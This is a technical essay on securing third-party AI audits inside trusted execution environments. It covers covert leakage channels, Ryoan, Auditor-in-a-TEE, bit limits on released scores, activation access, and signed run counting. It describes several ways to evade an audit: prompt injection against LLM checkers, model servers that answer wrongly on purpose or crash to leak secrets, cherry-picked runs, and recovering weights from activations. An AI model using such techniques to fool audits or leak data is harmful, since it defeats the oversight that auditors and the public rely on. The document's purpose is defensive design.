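Other channels are harder to notice. Many systems don't let a program open a file for writing while another program is reading it. A confined program can open and close a file for reading in a pattern while the program's owner keeps trying to write to that file, and each failed or successful attempt gives the owner one bit. A program can also switch between heavy computation and disk access, which changes the speed of other programs on the machine. This signal is noisy, but Lampson noted that a suitable encoding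 gets the data through as long as the effect isn't zero.

He sorted these leaks into three kinds, and an audit is open to all of them.

| Channel | Lampson's example | In an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | A file that the program writes and its owner reads later | A log, or memory left over from an earlier run |
| Legitimate | The bill | The score |
| Covert | The load on the system | The time a run takes |

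Lampson's first rule is that a confined program must remember nothing from one call to the next. He also proposed that the customer decide in advance what bill and system load the program's owner will see. The customer would calculate the bill from a published price list, and the operating system would slow the program down or add needless disk reads until its load matched the customer's specification. An audit can disguise its running time this way, but nobody can set the score in advance, because the audit has to determine it. For scores, the parties have to use Lampson's less demanding alternative of accepting some leakage and limiting the amount.

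They also have to set the limit beforehand because, as Lampson observed, a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a program that does its job badly leaves the customer with wrong results as evidence.

### Ryoan: no outside contact after the first secret

*Ryoan* (Hunt, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) describes a sandbox that applies similar rules inside SGX enclaves. In one of its examples, the genetic-testing company 23andMe analyses a customer's genes and medical history and passes part of the work to Amazon's machine-learning service. The customer trusts neither company with the data, and 23andMe doesn't want to reveal how it interprets genes. Each piece of a company's code, called a module, runs in its own enclave under a copy of Ryoan.

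1. Ryoan checks the module's machine code and rejects anything that could reach outside its memory or call the operating system directly. This part comes from Google's Native Client.
2. The module starts up. It may still read files and use the network, because it has seen no secrets.
3. Ryoan saves a copy of the module's memory.
4. Ryoan reads the whole input and hands it to the module. From this point on, the module cannot contact the operating system, and any files it uses exist only in the enclave's memory.
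5. When the module finishes, Ryoan pads or cuts the output to a length fixed in advance, encrypts it and sends it on.
6. Ryoan restores the saved memory, which erases everything the module learned.

The fixed output length in step 5 depends only on the length of the input. A spam filter returns the email with a rating attached, so its output might always be 16 bytes longer than the email. The host therefore learns nothing about the contents from the lengths of the encrypted messages it sees.

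Ryoan also labels data with a tag for each party whose secrets it may contain. A module that reads the data acquires its tags and can remove only its own company's tag. Amazon's module therefore cannot release a result that still carries 23andMe's tag. A second 23andMe module removes that tag after checking that the result doesn't expose 23andMe's methods.

In an audit, both parties should agree on a release rule before the run and have the core apply it, rather than copy this last step directly. The score would carry the developer's tag, and if the developer's own module decided when to remove that tag, the developer could block every bad score.

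Ryoan still leaks some information through running time. Hunt and colleagues explain that making every request take the same time would close this channel, but they left building that version for later. Their prototype lets a module use the channel only once per request. If the module can finish after any of eight preset intervals, its choice reveals three bits, since 2³ = 8.

Hunt and colleagues tested four services and compared each with the same software on ordinary Linux. Clearing a module's memory between requests is slow if it means restarting the module. In the email service, the virus scanner needed 24 seconds to load its database and about an eighth of a second to check an email. Restoring the module's saved memory instead took less than 10 milliseconds.

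| Service | Test input | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Spam and virus filter | 250 emails, 30% with attachments | 48% |
| Disease prediction | Health data of 20,000 invented users | 419% |
| Image recognition | 12 images | 27% |
| French-to-English translation | 30 short paragraphs | 91% |

Disease prediction slowed down most because each request needed only about a millisecond of useful work, so buffering, padding and resetting took up most of the time. An image took about two seconds. An audit that runs for minutes or hours and resets once at the end should spend an even smaller share of its time on these steps. The figures are partly simulated because Hunt and colleagues added delays to represent SGX features that Ryoan needs but the processor lacked.

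Two features of Ryoan fit audits poorly. First, it forbids loops between modules, so that no module sees the same data twice. This works for a multiple-choice test, which can send all its prompts to the model server and then all the answers to the scorer, but it rules out a test that bases each prompt on the model's last reply, unless the core treats the whole conversation as one request. Second, Ryoan limits the length of an output but not its content. This is enough when the result goes back to the person who supplied the data, but an audit's score goes to parties who must not learn the secrets behind it, so its content matters too.

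### Auditor-in-a-TEE: a signed plan and a one-bit answer

Auditor-in-a-TEE, an open-source program described in *Auditor-in-a-Box: Tools for Third-Party Auditing* (2026), also limits the content of an audit's output. Two parties who don't trust each other agree on a plan, and both sign it before either sends any data. The plan lists the inputs, the steps of the computation and the outputs each party will receive.

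A step is either Python code, whose exact text both parties sign, or a call to a named open-weight language model with written rules that the step must satisfy. The steps fall into three stages. The input stage checks whether the request is within the agreed scope, the query stage carries it out, and the output stage decides what to release. The program runs in a confidential virtual machine from Tinfoil.

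In the worked example, a user uploads a batch of her chat messages, and an AI company may ask only what share of the conversations are about work. The enclave does the following:

1. A language model checks that the company's question follows the agreed rules. If it doesn't, nothing else runs.
2. A model sorts the conversations into work and personal.
3. The output stage removes personal details and raw text and applies a minimum group size of three.
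4. The company receives the totals, and the user can see that it received nothing else.

Language models do some of the checking here, and a hostile party can try to fool them with instructions hidden in its data. The models are open, so the attacker can practise on its own copy until an attack works. The post suggests choosing at random among several models at run time, since an attack would then have to work on all of them. It also suggests letting each side add its own secret filter, with read-only access and tightly limited output.

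An output stage written in ordinary code is a better protection against leaks, because it works even if an attacker has fooled every model. If the code can return only yes or no, one run releases at most one bit. The attacker may still be able to choose the answer, so the limit does not make the audit's result valid.

The one-bit limit also applies only to the answer. The program keeps a public log of each stage's verdict, and a party can appeal a wrong result by correcting its data or proposing another question. After a successful appeal, a language model inside the enclave writes a summary of a few words for the log, such as "Corrected a misspelled name." If an attacker could steer that model to choose each of four words from a list of 1,000, the summary could carry about 40 bits. A fixed list of reasons would be safer, since choosing from eight reasons would add only three bits per appeal.

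The program is not yet safe for real secrets. *Auditor-in-a-Box* describes it as a basic prototype in which user data and the execution of plans "are not actually secure". Anyone can sign in as both parties and see each side's data, and no hostile user has seriously tested the design. The program is useful mainly as an example of a release rule short enough for both sides to read.

### How much a score can leak

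If a release rule allows *N* different results, one run can reveal at most *k* = log₂ *N* bits. Over *n* runs, an outsider sees one of *N*ⁿ = 2ⁿᵏ possible sequences of results, and so learns at most *nk* bits, however the hostile code divides the secret between runs. This limit does not cover leaks through timing or other visible behaviour.

The table compares two secrets. One is a 200-character test question, which takes 1,600 bits at 8 bits per character. The other is a model with eight billion weights, which takes 32 billion bits at 4 bits per weight.

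| Released result | Bits per run | Runs to leak the question | Runs to leak the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail | 1 | 1,600 | 32 billion |
| Accuracy to the nearest 5 points | 4.4 | 365 | 7.3 billion |
| Accuracy to the nearest point | 6.7 | 241 | 4.8 billion |
| Accuracy to 0.1 point | about 10 | about 160 | 3.2 billion |
| 500 separate pass-or-fail marks | 500 | 4 | 64 million |

A score is unlikely to leak a developer's whole model, but the auditor's questions are at much greater risk. The developer's model server receives every question and can give wrong answers on purpose, so it can influence the score without calculating it. If the audit releases a mark for each question, four audits could be enough to leak one question in full.

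A leak at the maximum rate would be conspicuous, because the score would jump between 3 and 96 per cent for no obvious reason. A careful attacker might change only the last digit of an accuracy reported to 0.1 point. That digit has ten possible values, so each run would leak 3.3 bits, and leaking the question would take 482 runs. But the server could compress the question first, because English text is predictable and the server contains a language model that predicts it very well. At 1.5 bits a character, it would have to leak only 300 bits, which takes 30 ten-bit scores or a single list of marks.

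Some valuable secrets are very small. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, note that companies may consider even the size of the weights or of the serving code highly sensitive. A ten-bit score can carry any whole number from 0 to 1,000, so if hostile test code could read how many layers a model has, it could send that number out in one run. The limit on output is therefore only a second defence, behind a narrow interface to the model.

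The time at which a run ends can leak more information than the score. The Attestable Audits prototype took about three hours to write 500 summaries. If hostile code could end a run of that length at any second, it would have 10,800 choices, enough to leak 13.4 bits. The core can prevent this by setting a deadline before the run and releasing the result at exactly that time, even if the tests finish early. The parties pay for some idle machine time, and a run that misses the deadline counts as a failure.

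A fixed deadline doesn't hide what the host can observe during the run. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) examines such signals on Intel TDX, including memory request patterns and competition for the processor's shared cache. According to the paper, most deployments leave these signals out of their threat models, so application developers have to deal with them without practical tools. The *nk* limit is most reliable when the host has no reason to help either party.

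### What rounding, run limits and noise cost

Rounding accuracy to the nearest point loses little precision on a test of 500 questions. Chance alone can move an accuracy near 50 per cent by about four points either way, while rounding moves it by at most half a point. Rounding to the nearest 5 points widens the margin of error from about 4.4 to 5.2 points and cuts the leak from 10 bits to 4.4.

The same rule would ruin a test for rare behaviour. In the Attestable Audits prototype, 12 of the 500 replies (2.4 per cent) were toxic, which the rule would round to zero. The core could instead report the number of toxic replies as a range, such as 0, 1–2, 3–5, 6–12, 13–25 or more than 25. These six possible results carry 2.6 bits and keep the distinctions that matter most.

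Leaving out the individual marks is a bigger loss. A model that answers 90 per cent of 500 questions safely may have failed all 50 questions about biological weapons, and the total score wouldn't reveal it. Separate scores for ten topics of 50 questions each would. They would carry about 57 bits, so leaking the example question would take at least 29 runs. The auditor may also need a count of unreadable answers, because these changed the prototype's multiple-choice accuracy by six points. A count of up to 500 adds nine bits.

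Limiting the number of runs lets each result be detailed but allows few of them. An auditor willing to risk leaking 160 bits of its tests could release 16 scores precise to 0.1 point, or two sets of ten topic scores, but not one full list of marks. The auditor needs repeat runs to test new versions of the model and to find mistakes in its own code. It can do much of the debugging on an open model, where leaks of weights don't matter, and save the restricted runs for the secret one.

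The limit has to cover all audits that involve the same secret. Two auditors that test the same model can pool what they learn about its weights, so the developer should add up the bits released by all audits of that model. The auditor should likewise count all the runs in which any developer's server has seen the same questions.

Repeating an identical run doesn't have to leak anything new. If the evaluation content has no access to a clock or random numbers, and the core derives the model's random choices from the hashes of the model and tests, the same inputs should give the same score each time. This takes some care on GPUs, where small differences in the order of calculations can change an answer. An auditor can still change one line of hostile test code so that it sends the next part of a secret, so the core has to count that as a new run even if the prompts are the same.

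Adding random noise to the score is a worse bargain for limiting leaks. Suppose the core adds noise with a standard deviation of *σ* = 3 points. A score between 0 and 100 has a variance *V* of at most 50² = 2,500, so information theory limits each run to

½ log₂(1 + *V*/*σ*²) = ½ log₂(1 + 2,500/9) ≈ 4.1 bits.

That is close to the 4.4 bits allowed by rounding to 5 points, but the margin of error is 7.3 points instead of 5.2. Noise is more useful against an auditor that compares two almost identical tests. If the score is 400 correct answers out of 500 and then 401 out of 501, the auditor can tell that the model answered the extra question correctly. Noise hides this difference, whereas rounding may reveal it when the score is near a rounding boundary.

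Anyone who can repeat the run can average the noise away, and a developer can keep the highest score. The best of ten scores with this noise will be 4.6 points too high on average. A core that adds noise should therefore generate it from a key unknown to the parties and the hashes of the model and tests, so that identical runs get identical noise.

### Tests that read the model's internals

Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank in Brussels, has designed an audit for tests that need more than a model's answers. The test code can read the model's activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer computes. According to McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company Tinfoil supplied the enclaves, the code can also change activations to see how the model's behaviour shifts, record which specialised parts of the model handle each token, and measure how sensitive the output is to each part of the input.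 Access controls limit what the auditor may do, and export controls restrict and monitor the data that leaves.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a similar arrangement. Test code would use a standard interface that provides signals for analysis without revealing the weights, and a controlled export process would limit how much of the model an auditor could extract. This access is meant to detect problems that questioning the model may miss, such as abilities it hides or dangerous knowledge that training failed to remove.

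These tests can produce very large outputs. Suppose an eight-billion-weight model has 32 layers, each computing 4,096 16-bit numbers per token. One token produces 2.1 million bits of activations. About 15,300 tokens, or 77 prompts of 200 tokens, produce as many bits as the model's weights take up when stored at 4 bits each.

An auditor can learn weights from activations without any hidden code. If a model contained the single multiplication *y* = *wx*, an auditor that saw *x* = 2 and *y* = 6 would know that *w* = 3. In a real model, *w* is a large table of numbers. If the table is 4,096 by 4,096, an auditor could solve for all of it, apart from rounding errors, by capturing the multiplication's input and output for 4,096 sufficiently different tokens, which is about 20 prompts. Recovering weights is much harder if the auditor sees activations only between complete layers, because each layer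 combines several tables with other operations. The controls therefore need to specify where the test code may read activations as well as how much it may export.

The safest approach is to do the analysis inside the enclave. Test code could train a small classifier to tell from the activations whether the model is hiding an ability, then release only the classifier's accuracy, which takes ten bits. But the auditor then can't search the raw data for unexpected patterns. The auditor could explore an open model first and run only the finished analysis on the secret one, though the secret model may hide abilities differently.

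Pour Demain tested the technical part on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights, using eight GPUs and vllm-lens, a library from the UK's AI Security Institute. McCann-Sayles and Verma report that using an enclave added 33 to 38 per cent to the tests' running time. An enclave normally adds 5 to 7 per cent, because the processor can start a long series of GPU operations with a single instruction. To read the activations, the processor has to send each instruction separately, over a connection that the enclave must encrypt.

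The percentages leave out most of the slowdown. In one set of timings, a task took 0.445 seconds normally, outside an enclave, 1.567 seconds with vllm-lens, and 2.168 seconds with both vllm-lens and the enclave. The full test took almost five times as long as normal operation, mostly because of the way vllm-lens runs the model. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that slowing down only the layers under study would recover some of the speed.

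### Counting runs and reporting failures

A release rule must also prevent a party from choosing which results others see. Suppose a model's answers vary from run to run, so that it has a one-in-five chance of passing a test. In ten independent runs, it has an 89 per cent chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the developer publishes only a passing run, the result is very misleading even though its attestation is genuine.

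The evaluation content cannot be trusted to write its own report, because it could name any model, claim that this was the first run, or leave out a failure. The core has to attach the hashes and have the hardware sign them with the score, which the pseudocode of Schnabl and colleagues omits. It also has to number the run and record how it ended.

A core cannot keep the count by itself, because an enclave loses its memory when it shuts down. If it stored the count on disk, the host could restore an older copy of the file. The auditor or a public log should keep the count instead.

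1. The core signs a start record with its measurement, the hashes of the model and tests, and a deadline.
2. The auditor or log adds the next run number and returns a signed confirmation.
3. Only then does the core start the tests.
4. At the deadline, the core signs either the score or the word "failed", together with the run number.
5. If no final record arrives, the auditor or log marks the run as unfinished.

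The start record matters because the host can switch off the machine at any time, and a model server could be written to crash when it detects that it is performing badly. In either case, readers would see that run 7 started but never produced a score. They couldn't tell whether a power cut or a dishonest developer caused this, but a long list of unfinished runs should make them suspicious. Auditor-in-a-TEE's log is meant to work similarly for appeals, since a party that keeps trying new excuses leaves a record of every rejection.

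Failure reports need the same limits as scores. Test code that crashes whenever a certain bit of a secret is 1 leaks that bit, and a detailed error message could leak a whole question. Reporting every failure only as "failed" adds one possible result to a scale of 1,001 scores, which barely changes the ten-bit limit. However, honest auditors will sometimes have to find out why a test failed without seeing an error message. They can reproduce many faults on an open model, but not those that occur only with the secret model.

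The numbering covers only runs that reach the auditor or the log. An auditor that keeps its tests secret can count the runs it supplies, but if the tests are public, a developer can practise on its own machines as often as it likes and request a numbered run only when it expects a good score. *Auditor-in-a-Box* describes the same limit in its own checks, which can prove that an agreed process took place but not that nothing else happened elsewhere. It proposes that a human auditor with access to the company's systems return periodically to look for activity outside the process.
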